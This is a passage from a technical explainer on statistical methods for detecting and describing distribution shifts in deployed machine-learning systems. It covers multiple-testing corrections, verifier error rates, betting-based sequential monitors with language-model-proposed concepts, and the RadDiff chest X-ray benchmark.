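where q is the acceptable rate. It then reports the first k candidates. Suppose that the five smallest of 30 p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and that the others are above 0.1. With q = 0.10, the first five thresholds are 0.0033, 0.0067, 0.0100, 0.0133 and 0.0167. The first four candidates pass, whereas Bonferroni would keep only the first. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, which near-duplicate candidates may not satisfy.

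Zhong and colleagues applied this procedure to D5 with q = 0.10. From the system's 3,296 discoveries, they picked 21 that seemed likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 samples, paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to judge samples for them, and kept 13. Because of that selection, the result doesn't estimate how often D5 is right. A monitor that repeats its tests every week also needs to control false alarms over time, which the next section covers.

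### Data the proposer has not seen

These corrections assume that nobody used the test data to write the candidates. Suppose that pacemakers are equally common in both sets, but the proposer's sample happens to show them in six of 20 deployment images and one of 20 reference images. The proposer will probably mention pacemakers. A test on the same 40 images would then give a p-value of about 0.04 and seem to confirm the candidate, even though the same chance imbalance produced both the candidate and the evidence for it.

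VisDiff's verifier scores the full sets, including the images that the proposer saw. This overlap matters more when the sets are small. Most sets in VisDiff's benchmark have 100 images, and the proposer's three random draws of 20 cover about half of them. In a monitor with 10,000 images per set, 60 images would hardly affect the result.

Choosing the top-scoring candidate and measuring its difference on the same data tends to overstate that difference. Larger sets reduce this bias but don't remove it. Suppose that 30 independent candidates are each true of 20% of both sets, and that the verifier scores 500 images from each set. The measured differences will scatter around zero with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the largest will be about five points on average. An operator who reads only the top result will see a rise of about five points even though the true rates are equal.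 The iterative version of *RadDiff* adds to this problem because it returns the highest-scoring candidates to the proposer for another round, so later candidates depend on scores from the full sets. Training a classifier on all the images to choose the proposer's examples has a similar effect.

The remedy is to split each set at random before starting. The system writes, ranks and refines candidates on one half, and the operator computes the final rates and p-values on the other. All images of the same patient should go into the same half, because otherwise the two halves are not independent.

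Zhong and colleagues split the data for D5 this way, into an exploration half and a validation half. But the system had access only to the exploration half, so its verifier tested candidates on the same texts that the proposer sampled from. The verifier's strict threshold, p < 0.001, partly makes up for this. If there were no real differences and 60 independent candidates had come from different data, at least one would pass about 6% of the time. The researchers kept the validation half for the crowdworkers' checks. An automatic monitor has no crowdworkers, so its verifier should run on the held-out half.

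VisDiff doesn't generally use separate data to propose and test differences, but Dunlap and colleagues did check one set of results on new data. They compared images from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using one collection of prompts to propose differences and another to test them. The AUROC of "vibrant colors" was 0.72 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second, and that of "artworks placed on stands or in frames" was 0.64 and 0.66. They also confirmed the difference in frames without CLIP, using an edge detector that found long, straight white lines in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older version's. Such a check is valuable because the verifier's mistakes don't affect it.

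### Testing thousands of concepts

Using sparse autoencoders raises the number of tests from 30 to thousands. Jacob Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which 100 have really changed. Testing each concept at the 5% level will wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 that haven't changed, so even if the tests find all 100 real changes, about 83% of the findings will be false.

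Carlson's procedure starts with a list of concepts that doesn't depend on the data under study, such as one from an existing SAE trained on other texts. The analyst therefore doesn't need to hold out data to test whether concepts changed. For each concept, the procedure records whether it appears in each text and computes the difference between the groups. It then sets the threshold so that the probability of k or more false findings is at most 5%. With k = 1, this is the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. With k = 5, the analyst accepts that up to four findings may be false in order to detect more real changes.

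The threshold comes from simulating the differences that chance alone would produce. The procedure subtracts each concept's average, multiplies all of a text's values by the same random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and adds up the results for each concept. Because the concepts in a text share a random number, those that tend to appear together also rise and fall together in the simulation. The procedure repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that the kth largest difference exceeds in only 5% of runs. This method estimates the actual relationship between the tests, instead of allowing for the worst possible one as Bonferroni does. The mathematical guarantee holds only for small k.

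Carlson applied the new method to a survey in which some Americans had read an expert's account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand. The data covered 758 people and 5,420 concepts. Using the Bonferroni correction, Carlson found 97 concepts whose frequency had changed. The new method raised this to 106 with k = 1 and 162 with k = 5. With 95% confidence, at most four of the 162 are false. Carlson also shows how to turn this into a limit on the share of findings that are false. With a limit of 10%, one could add the 13 next-strongest concepts, because even if all 13 were false, at most 17 of the 175 findings would be false.

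The guarantee covers only the concepts. Their names come from a language model, which names each concept once the test is done, using the texts in which the concept is most active. To check the names, Carlson set aside 15% of the responses and had another language model use each name to predict which of them contained the concept. Carlson counted a name as good only if these predictions were more than 75% accurate. This is a weak standard for rare concepts, because if a concept appears in 5% of texts, a model that always answers no is 95% accurate. Carlson also defines versions of this check based on precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found), which avoid this problem.

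Carlson suggests checking whether a procedure works as claimed by assigning people to fake groups at random and running it again. This check works with any of the methods in this section. A monitoring team could split its reference set at random, call one half "deployment", and run the whole system, including the proposer. Any change the system then reports is false. Twenty such runs would give a rough idea of how often to expect a false description.

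### Significance and size

As with a shift alarm, a low p-value doesn't mean the change is large. Suppose a description holds for 20% of 10,000 reference images and 21.5% of 10,000 deployment images. The standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so the difference is 2.6 standard errors and p is about 0.009. With 500 images from each set and the same rates, p would be about 0.56. The change is equally small in both cases, and someone who used the description to guess which set an image came from would be right 50.75% of the time.

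The operator should therefore get an interval for the difference, here 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points, as well as the two rates. If the team has decided in advance that changes below five points don't matter, it can conclude from this interval, but not from the p-value alone, that the difference is too small to matter.

A difference can be important even when its AUROC is low. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in parts of Singapore and Boston, and the description "people in construction zones" had an AUROC of only about 0.54 or 0.55. Dataset labels and outside statistics supported all of the top eight descriptions, including this one. A company moving its self-driving cars from Boston to Singapore would want to know about the construction zones. The AUROC also depends on the verifier. If SigLIP 2 often fails to recognise a construction zone in a small, blurred picture, the AUROC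 will be close to 0.5 even when the true rates are far apart.

### Equal mistakes hide differences

For a yes-or-no verifier, two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of images with the property for which the verifier answers yes. Specificity is the share of images without it for which the verifier answers no. If the true rate is p, the verifier reports

p* = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p).

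*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about safety models for drug discovery, derives what happens when both numbers are the same in the two samples. The false alarms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · true difference.

If a verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, true rates of 50% and 20% are measured as 55% and 34%, so a true difference of 30 percentage points appears as 21. This kind of error can hide changes but doesn't create them. It is still a risk for an operator who wants to rule out a large change, because a team that acts only on differences above 25 points would wrongly dismiss this one.

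If the team knows the error rates, it can reverse the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the deployment set, this gives (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.50, the true rate. The correction is less reliable when the verifier is less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is small. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.2, an error of two percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

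Rare properties are particularly difficult to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers policy-violating content that makes up 0.1% of a platform's total. If a language model finds 90% of it and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured rate will be about 0.19%, and about half of the flagged content will not violate the policy.

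### Unequal mistakes create differences

A new scanner or a worse camera can change how often the verifier is wrong. Suppose no image in either set shows a chest drain. On the sharp reference images, the verifier's specificity is 0.95, so it reports drains in 5% of them. On the blurred deployment images, its specificity falls to 0.85, so it reports drains in 15%. The operator sees a rise of ten percentage points that comes entirely from the verifier's errors.

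The usual statistical precautions don't catch this error. With 500 images from each set, the p-value is below one in a million, so the candidate easily passes a Bonferroni correction. Testing on held-out images gives the same false result because they are just as blurred, and adding more images only makes that result look more certain.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails if the team measures the error rates on reference images and uses them for both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly assumes that error rates measured on some data apply to other data. The study used a classifier to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The labelled examples contained no pairs from two human reviewers, but the study applied the same rates to such pairs, which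 the paper calls "a plausible but untested assumption". This kind of assumption is less plausible after a drift alarm, because the alarm is evidence that the inputs have changed.

D5's results suggest that a verifier's error rates can differ between the two sets in practice. For five discoveries, Zhong and colleagues list the difference between the sets as measured by the verifier and by crowdworkers. The verifier's figure was larger every time, and more than twice as large in four cases. For "mentions lack of legroom" in reviews of two related airlines, it was 0.38 against 0.16. Overfitting to the exploration half probably doesn't explain the gap, since there were thousands of texts. If the crowdworkers were right, equal error rates can't explain it either, because they would shrink the difference the verifier measured. But the crowdworkers' figures may be too low, because each was an average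 of how certain three people were, and cautious answers would bring the two sets closer together.

The way to find out is to label some images from each set by hand and estimate the verifier's errors separately. A random sample works for common properties. For a rare one, it will contain too few positive cases to measure sensitivity, so it is better to sample from the images where the verifier answered yes and from those where it answered no. The true rate is then

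p = (share of yes answers) · (fraction of those that are correct) + (share of no answers) · (fraction of those that are wrong).

In the chest drain example, a radiologist who looked at 100 "yes" images from each set would find no drains, and the supposed increase would disappear. Checking another 100 "no" images from each set would show whether the verifier was missing real drains, although if none of the 100 had a drain, up to about 3% of the "no" images in that set could still have one. The images must be chosen at random within each group, because old, already labelled images may be easier or harder for the verifier than the ones it has just scored.

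For common properties, a simpler method doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. The team labels a random sample from each set, then adjusts the result by adding the verifier's rate on the whole set minus its rate on the sample. If people find the property in 12% of the sample, and the verifier finds it in 18% of the sample and 20% of the whole set, the estimate is 12% + (20% − 18%) = 14%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version, PPI++, which multiplies the adjustment by a factor that minimises the uncertainty.

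Human labellers can also make more mistakes on one set than the other. Zhong and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who associate women with family life might be more likely to decide that a woman's account mentions family, which would produce a false difference between women and men. Labellers should therefore, as far as possible, not know which set an example comes from. They also need the right expertise, since a crowdworker can't reliably say whether an X-ray shows a chest drain.

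## Monitoring a data stream with concepts that a language model proposes

The methods so far describe a difference after a separate test has raised an alarm, so they may describe a real difference that didn't cause the alarm. Suppose a test on embeddings raises an alarm because a new X-ray machine prints a different label in the corner of every image. In the same month, more patients come from intensive care, and a proposer told to ignore printed labels reports "tubes are visible". The alarm will keep going off even if the number of intensive-care patients later returns to normal, because the new label will still be on the images.

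Detecting a shift and explaining it also require different information. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) points out that one changed feature is enough to detect a shift, whereas a good explanation should cover all the features that changed. Its method takes the time of the change from a detector, trains a new classifier to tell earlier data from later data, and explains that classifier. The explanation therefore describes the classifier, which may rely on different features from the detector. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) argues that nobody can formally define a good explanation of drift, because what counts as one depends on the field and the problem.

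The mismatch can be worse when a language model explains the change using only its training data. In *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) run ten algorithms on a single series of numbers, such as a share price, and keep the changes that enough of them detect. A language model then receives the date, size and direction of each change and suggests a historical event that might explain it. The model can also search documents that the user supplies. Without them, the explanation depends on what the training data contained about that date, and a coincidental event could seem as convincing as the real cause.

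The alternative is to test the description itself, so that the alarm goes off because the described property has become more or less common. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Failing Conceptually*, using artificial images of simple shapes. They trained a model to predict labelled concepts, such as size and position, and tested each concept for a change. This detected changes in size that tests on an ordinary shape classifier's outputs mostly missed, but it required a fixed list of concepts and labelled examples of each. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) runs several monitors side by side, each on features chosen to represent one type of shift. For example, if the monitor on a camera's input images fires, the suggested remedy is to replace the sensors. This method also covers only the types of shift that its users anticipated.

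*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need a list of concepts in advance. It uses a language model to propose concepts while the data arrive, and can change them after every observation. It is difficult to do this without causing too many false alarms.

### False alarms over time

An operator who tests each day's data separately and acts on p < 0.05 will get a false alarm every 20 days on average. Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem, because someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even if nothing has changed (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*). The Bonferroni correction doesn't apply directly either, since monitoring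 has no fixed number of tests.

Monitoring therefore uses a different measure of false alarms, the average run length (ARL), which is the expected number of observations before the first alarm when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a general way to guarantee a minimum ARL without assuming a particular shape for the data's distribution. They tried it on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, with an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. They had specified in advance that they were looking for a rise in the average points difference, but someone monitoring X-rays or clinical notes usually can't be so specific about what will change.

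### The betting game

The method treats monitoring as a game in which the monitor bets that the data have changed. Before each observation, it uses the earlier ones to choose a witness function f_t, which should give higher values after the change than before it. It then receives the new observation X_t and computes the return

r_t = f_t(X_t) − mean of f_t over the calibration set.

The calibration set is a small reference set from before the change. Suppose the witness function is 1 for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and 0 for others, and half of the calibration reviews mention it. A new review that mentions ambiance gives a return of 0.5, and one that doesn't gives −0.5. If new reviews mention ambiance as often as before, the returns average zero.

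The monitor's total winnings, M, start at zero. Before each observation, it adds one new dollar and bets a fraction λ of everything it has:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t).

The method adds a new dollar each time because nobody knows when the change will come. A single dollar bet from the start would typically lose value before the change, leaving little to grow afterward, whereas a recently added dollar has had little time to shrink.

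The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 0.01. If λ = 0.5 and every return is 0.5, each step adds a dollar to M and multiplies the result by 1.25. M is 1.25 after one observation, 2.81 after two, 85.9 after 13 and 108.7 after 14, which sets off the alarm. In the restaurant example, these observations are 14 reviews in a row that mention ambiance. If half of all reviews mention it, the chance that any given 14 reviews all do is about one in 16,000.

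In practice, some bets gain money and others lose it. If mentions of ambiance rise from 50% to 88% of reviews, each dollar will typically grow by about 18% per review, and M will pass 100 after roughly 18 reviews. This assumes that the monitor bets on ambiance from the start. A real monitor has to learn to do so first, which takes more reviews.

The threshold controls the ARL because the game is fair when nothing has changed. The average return is then zero, so the expected value of M grows only by the dollar added at each observation, and is t after t observations. Shin and colleagues show that whenever the monitor stops, the expected value of M is no more than the expected number of observations. M is at least 1/α when the alarm goes off, so the ARL is at least 1/α.

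The right α depends on how much data arrives. At a hospital that produces 50 notes a day, a threshold of 100 could allow a false alarm every two days. To limit false alarms to an average of one a year, the hospital would need a threshold of 18,250. The higher threshold wouldn't delay detection much, because M grows exponentially after a change. With constant returns of 0.5, the alarm would come at the 37th observation instead of the 14th.

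Since the ARL is an average, a false alarm can still come early. Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m × α for the exact version of the method, in which the monitor knows the true pre-change mean. For the hospital above, this bound is about 8% for the first 30 days. One could instead limit the probability of ever having a false alarm, but detection would usually take longer.

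### What the guarantee requires

No hospital knows the true average of every possible witness function before the change. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from the calibration set, so their guarantee is asymptotic. It says that the ARL will be at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows, but not how large the set must be. It also has these conditions:

- The monitor chooses each witness function using only earlier observations from the stream. The choice must not depend on the calibration set or on anything computed from it, including the monitor's own past returns.
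- The values of the witness functions stay between −B and B for some fixed B, and λ is at most 1/(2B). With values between 0 and 1, λ can be up to 0.5, which is what the experiments used.
- The witness functions come from a limited class (a Glivenko–Cantelli class), for which averages over a large enough calibration set are close to the true averages for every function at once.
- The calibration set is a random sample from the pre-change distribution, and is independent of the stream. The observations in the stream are also independent of each other.
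- The alarm times under no change satisfy a technical condition called uniform integrability, which keeps very long runs from dominating the average. If the expected run length grew without limit instead, it would exceed 1/α anyway.

The first condition matters because a monitor that had access to the calibration set could exploit chance gaps in it. Suppose that 10% of reviews mention parking but none of the 30 calibration reviews do. The chance of this is only about 4% for parking alone, but among many such topics, at least one is likely to be missing. A monitor that searched the calibration set for missing topics could bet on parking and gain 0.1 per review on average, even though the distribution of reviews had not changed.

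A small calibration set can cause false alarms even when the monitor isn't run on it. If half of all reviews mention ambiance but only 12 of the 30 calibration reviews do, the estimated mean is 0.4 instead of 0.5. A dollar bet on ambiance would then typically grow by about 2% per review, even if the share of reviews that mention ambiance stays the same. If 18 of the 30 mention it, the estimate is 0.6, and the monitor is slow to detect a real rise.

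Zhou and colleagues checked how much this matters by simulating 2,000 streams without a change for each of several settings. The measured ARL was above the target except with a calibration set of ten observations and a target of 10,000. With 30 observations and a target of 300, the alarm times were distributed much like those of a monitor that knew the true mean.

This is good evidence that 30 reference examples are often enough, but the results are averages over simulated streams that each had their own calibration set, and an operator has only one. Sets that overestimate the mean could produce very long runs, which would raise the average and hide early alarms from other sets. This would fit the results for a fixed witness function, where the measured ARL was far above the target. A monitor that keeps changing its witness function is less affected, since the errors for different functions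 should partly cancel. Still, an operator with more than 30 reference examples should use more of them, and could rerun the monitor on old data with different random calibration sets to see how much the alarm times vary.

Independence is also a strong assumption for real data. If a clinic sees different patients on Mondays, or one doctor writes a long run of notes, the stream will contain patterns that a monitor can learn to bet on. The monitor might then raise an alarm about an ordinary weekly cycle.

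### How the monitor chooses its concepts

All the adaptive monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested estimate when the change might have happened, label the observations before that point 0 and those after it 1, and train a logistic regression classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's output becomes the witness function for the next observation. If nothing has changed, the classifier has only learned noise, so its bets should neither gain nor lose on average. A poor guess about what changed delays the alarm but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

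This also avoids splitting the data in half, which the previous section recommended for comparing two fixed sets. The monitor first tests its current description on each new observation, and only then uses the observation to improve the description.

The monitors differ in how they represent the data. One uses embeddings and another uses features from a sparse autoencoder. The concept monitor uses yes/no questions that GPT-4.1-mini writes and answers. It adapts a method from *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) for building classifiers that people can understand. The monitor has four steps.

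First, the language model extracts short keyphrases from each observation. For restaurant reviews, the prompt specifies phrases of one or two words, with synonyms and broader terms, and limits the list to what the review explicitly mentions. The operator can also use the prompt to say what kinds of change matter. For clinical notes, for example, it could cover content and leave out writing style.

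Next, a program called BERTopic sorts the keyphrases into 25 clusters, or topics, and records which topics appear in each observation. The monitor then looks for the time at which a few topics changed most. For a possible change before observation τ, and a set S of topics, it computes

score(τ, S) = (n_before · n_after / t) · ‖mean_before − mean_after‖² − |S|.

Here n_before and n_after are the numbers of observations on each side, t is their total, and the means cover only the topics in S. The last term subtracts one point for each topic, which discourages including topics that have changed little. With 80 observations before and 20 after, the first factor is 80 × 20/100 = 16. If the topics are uncorrelated and on a common scale, a topic is then worth including only if its average has moved by more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

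In the third step, the language model turns the topics that changed most into precise questions. Feng and colleagues explain that "diabetes" is only a keyphrase, whereas "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" is a concept that one can check for every patient. In one run on restaurant reviews, the topic "atmosphere" had risen by 18 percentage points and a topic about prices by 15, while one about the overall experience and friendly staff had fallen by 21. The prompt includes such figures, along with example reviews and the questions already in use. This doesn't always prevent repetition, since two of the three questions in this run were about the restaurant's atmosphere.

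Finally, the language model answers each question for every past observation, with a number from 0 to 1 when the answer is uncertain. The monitor uses the same score as before to choose up to four concepts and a new estimate of when the change happened. It trains its classifier on these concepts alone, so the classifier is sparse and an operator can see which questions it uses and how the answers have changed.

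The language model also answers the questions for the calibration set, but the monitor uses those answers only to compute the return. The model answers one question about one observation at a time, so that answers about new and old observations come from the same procedure. The procedure still changes if the provider silently updates the model, which Zhou and colleagues warn would break the false-alarm guarantee. They leave this problem to future work. An operator can avoid it by running an open model that nobody else can change.

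### Three experiments

Zhou and colleagues compared the adaptive monitors with ones that use a fixed measure. Some fixed monitors measured distance from the centre of the calibration examples. Others followed a direction in embedding space between two written descriptions, such as "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill". Another monitor, Oracle, was given the true direction of the change to provide an upper bound on performance.

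The researchers also tested an ensemble that averages the winnings of the embedding and concept monitors. Shin and colleagues had shown that such an average keeps the guarantee. If one monitor gains nothing, the other's winnings have to reach 200 instead of 100, which takes 17 observations instead of 14 in the example with constant returns. An operator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can therefore run both monitors with little loss of speed.

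Each stream of restaurant reviews or bird photographs had 50 observations before the change and 300 after it. The monitors placed no bets during the first 30 observations, to collect enough data for a first estimate. The researchers measured the average number of observations between the change and the alarm. If a monitor raised no alarm, they counted the delay as lasting to the end of the stream. The table ranks the monitors, except Oracle, by speed.

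| Data | What changed | Fastest | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance, 52% to 88% | Concepts | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills, 17% to 64% | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns, 30% to 95% | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Edits to AI-drafted clinical notes | Update to the AI scribe | Embeddings and ensemble | Sparse autoencoder and concepts |

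The concept monitor did best on restaurant reviews, where it was only slightly slower than Oracle. It quickly found questions such as "Does the review mention ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" Reviews differ in many ways, including length, tone and type of food. An embedding mixes all of these differences together, but the concept monitor could ignore the irrelevant ones once it had found the right question.

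Designing a fixed monitor around the known change helped surprisingly little. The monitor that tracked the direction in embedding space from a typical review to "a restaurant review that comments on the ambiance or decor of the restaurant" was slow to detect the change. The researchers conclude that it is hard to write text that points in the right direction in that space. A yes/no question avoids this problem because the language model reads the review and answers the question directly.

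The bird photographs showed seabirds such as gulls, puffins and pelicans. When the change involved yellow bills, the concept monitor found questions about yellow beaks. When it involved white crowns, all the adaptive monitors detected it in about the same time and much faster than the fixed ones, which suggests that this change was easy to detect in any representation.

Some of the concepts for white crowns named the opposite attribute, as in "Does the image show a bird with a dark head or dark crown?" The change can still be detected, because the classifier can give such a concept a negative weight and bet that it will become rarer. But an operator who saw the question without the rates before and after the change might conclude that dark-headed birds had become more common. Even with the rates, "fewer dark crowns" is less precise than "more white crowns", since a crown can also be grey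 or brown.

Zhou and colleagues say in their summary that concept monitors were fastest for sparse changes that people can describe. This is true of the restaurant reviews, but the ensemble was faster for both bird shifts. The ensemble includes the concept monitor, so the results still support using concepts, though mostly in combination with embeddings. The concept monitor and the ensemble had only 30 runs per setting, compared with 100 for the others, so small differences between the two may be due to chance.

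The evidence about the concept monitor's false alarms is indirect. The researchers ran the monitors that don't use a language model on 100 streams without a change for each of the review and bird settings, and the run lengths were consistent with the target or above it. They argue that this result also applies to the concept monitor, because the language model affects only the choice of features. That argument is sound if the model's answers don't drift, but a team should still test the whole system on unchanged data.

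### An update to an AI scribe

The third experiment used data from a deployed AI scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. The scribe's company may change the model without explaining what changed. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, for example, physicians noticed that after updates, drafts used more formal language and repeated diagnoses less often.

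Zhou and colleagues studied a 25 February 2026 update to the scribe used by rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company gave the date but didn't say what it had changed. The researchers collected 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, using only the section on the history of the patient's illness. The monitors received only the clinician's edits to the draft, meaning each deletion, insertion or replacement with three words of context on either side.

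Each stream had 100 notes from before the update and 150 from after it, and betting began after the first 75. The ensemble and the monitor that used embeddings were the fastest. The concept monitor was slower than these but much faster than the fixed monitors. The researchers attribute this to the breadth of the update, which changed the overall structure of the drafts and made them more concise, affecting many kinds of edit at once. An embedding can capture all of these changes together, while the concept monitor has to find questions for them and can use only four at a time.

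The concepts were still useful for working out what had changed. At the end of 18 streams, the monitor was using 72 concepts, four per stream. A language model sorted them into three themes. The table gives the average share of notes for which the answer was yes.

| Theme | Concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content in the draft, or its removal | 46 | 79% | 60% |
| Missing or incorrect clinical information, or its correction | 21 | 56% | 61% |
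| Missing or incorrect non-clinical information, or its correction | 5 | 51% | 67% |

The first row suggests that the new drafts contained less clutter for clinicians to remove, which matches what many rheumatologists reported. The match is not entirely independent, because the researchers based the first two themes partly on those reports and on the company's stated purpose for the update. Similar findings from different streams are not separate confirmations either, because the 18 streams drew on the same 490 notes.

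The other two rows are less reassuring. In one stream, the share of notes in which the clinician corrected inaccurate information, such as medication orders or treatment details, rose from 54% to 74%. The new drafts might have contained more mistakes, clinicians might have had more time to correct them once there was less to delete, or the language model might have been more likely to detect corrections when fewer other edits surrounded them. But in another stream, the share of drafts with missing or incorrect medication, treatment or procedure details fell from 59% to 43%. To find out whether the drafts became less accurate, someone would have to compare a sample of them with what the patients and doctors said.

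An alarm from the concept monitor therefore identifies what the monitor was betting on but doesn't fully describe the update. After an alarm, an operator can split the data at the estimated date of the change and compare the two sets with the methods from earlier sections. This matters even more with the ensemble, because its alarm may come mainly from the embedding monitor, in which case the concepts are again only an explanation after the fact. The operator can check which monitor contributed most by looking at how much each had won when the alarm went off.

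The experiment was also easier than live monitoring in some ways. Notes for the streams were drawn at random from each 60-day period, which removed weekly cycles and gradual trends. Every stream had one abrupt change, whereas a hospital that introduces an update one department at a time would see a gradual change.

Cost could become a problem in longer deployments. The streams had at most 350 observations, and a typical one cost between $1.64 and $3.42 for birds and reviews and $13.59 for clinical notes. Whenever the monitor tries a new question, the language model has to answer it for the whole history and the calibration set. At 50 notes a day, the history would reach 18,250 notes after a year, and two new questions would require over 36,000 answers. An operator could limit this by keeping only the last few thousand notes and by looking for new concepts once a day instead of after every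 note. The guarantee allows both, since the monitor can use as little of the past as the operator chooses, but the monitor would take longer to detect a slow change or switch to a better question.

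## Describing differences between sets of chest X-rays

On photographs of everyday subjects, VisDiff's top description usually matched the true difference between two sets. For *RadDiff*, a team at Stanford University ran VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, and it scored 1 out of 57. The team then adapted it to radiology step by step and raised the score to 27. Most of the gain came from replacing general-purpose models with medical ones. The test pairs mostly concern diseases and medical devices, so they are weak evidence of how well the method describes differences caused by new scanners or image processing, which are common causes of drift.

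### Sorting X-rays by their reports

The team built its benchmark, RadDiffBench, from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with radiologists' written reports. GPT-4o read sample reports and proposed 150 differences that two sets of X-rays might have. Radiologists kept the 57 that they considered clinically useful. They rated 23 as easy (such as an enlarged heart versus a normal one), 21 as medium (such as fluid around the right lung versus no fluid), and 13 as hard (such as a displaced rib fracture versus none).

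No existing classifier can reliably recognise every finding someone might name, so the team sorted the images using their reports. A keyword search retrieved reports that mentioned a finding. GPT-4o-mini then read each one and assigned its image to set A, set B or neither, quoting its evidence. This gave about 600 images per set, although a table in the paper lists an average of 614 per pair. Radiologists checked the sorting and found it nearly perfect.

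Reports can contain information that the image lacks, because radiologists compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. One hard pair contrasts stable consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) with consolidation that is getting worse, and another contrasts a worsening opacity with no significant change. A system that receives each X-ray without the earlier ones can't observe either difference directly. The benchmark also covers fewer distinct findings than its size suggests, since at least eight of the 57 pairs concern heart size.

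### From one point to 27

The table shows the result after each addition. A partial match scores half a point, as in VisDiff's tests. Acc@N is the average score of the best candidate anywhere in the list.

| System | Acc@1 | Points out of 57 | Acc@N | Acc@1 on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.75% | 1 | 29% | 0% |
| + medical captions | 9.65% | 5.5 | 78% | 8% |
| + medical verifier | 28.95% | 16.5 | 78% | 8% |
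| + prompts written for radiology | 29.82% | 17 | 84% | 8% |
| + images alongside captions | 33.33% | 19 | 87% | 0% |
| + refinement, using the top 5 candidates | 43.86% | 25 | 89% | 15% |
| + refinement, using the top 10 instead | 45.61% | 26 | 86% | 19% |
| + visual search (the full RadDiff) | 47.37% | 27 | 90% | 23% |

The medical captions came from CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. They improved the candidates, raising Acc@N from 29% to 78%. The medical verifier, CheXzero, replaced general-purpose CLIP and tripled the top-ranked score without improving the list of candidates.

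A verifier can have this much effect because it detects some findings better than others. As explained in the section on checking descriptions, if a yes-or-no verifier has the same error rates on both sets, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Suppose fluid around the lungs appears in every image in set A and none in set B, while catheters appear in 60% of set A and 30% of set B. If the factor is 0.1 for fluid and 0.5 for catheters, the measured differences are 0.10 and 0.15, and catheters rank first. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, so it probably detects visible objects better than subtle findings in the lungs. RadDiff's verifiers use similarity scores instead of yes-or-no answers, but poor detection of a finding still shrinks its measured difference.

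Other hospitals may gain less from the change of verifier, because CheXzero's training set, MIMIC-CXR, may include many of the benchmark's images and their reports. Medical training also doesn't guarantee a good verifier. In *Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions* (2025), BiomedCLIP, another medical model, predicted every label too often on radiology images when used without further training. A verifier that detects every feature in every image has a factor close to zero.

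Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, ran CheXzero on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from outside MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero's average AUROC over five findings was 0.56, barely better than chance. A score this low would be a serious problem for a verifier, but it may come from a fault in the labels or the processing rather than from CheXzero. In the same supplement, 13 other networks also averaged only 0.48 to 0.51 on CheXpert, while networks trained on a different collection scored 0.82 to 0.88 in the main experiment. A hospital should therefore measure a verifier's accuracy on its own images.

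### Refinement and visual search

Refinement puts the best candidates and their scores into the next prompt and asks the language model to improve on them. In one pair of X-ray sets, the hearts were normal in set A and enlarged in set B. After the first round, the top candidate was normal blood vessels in the lungs, which scored 0.846, and normal heart size came third with 0.830. After refinement, normal heart size came first.

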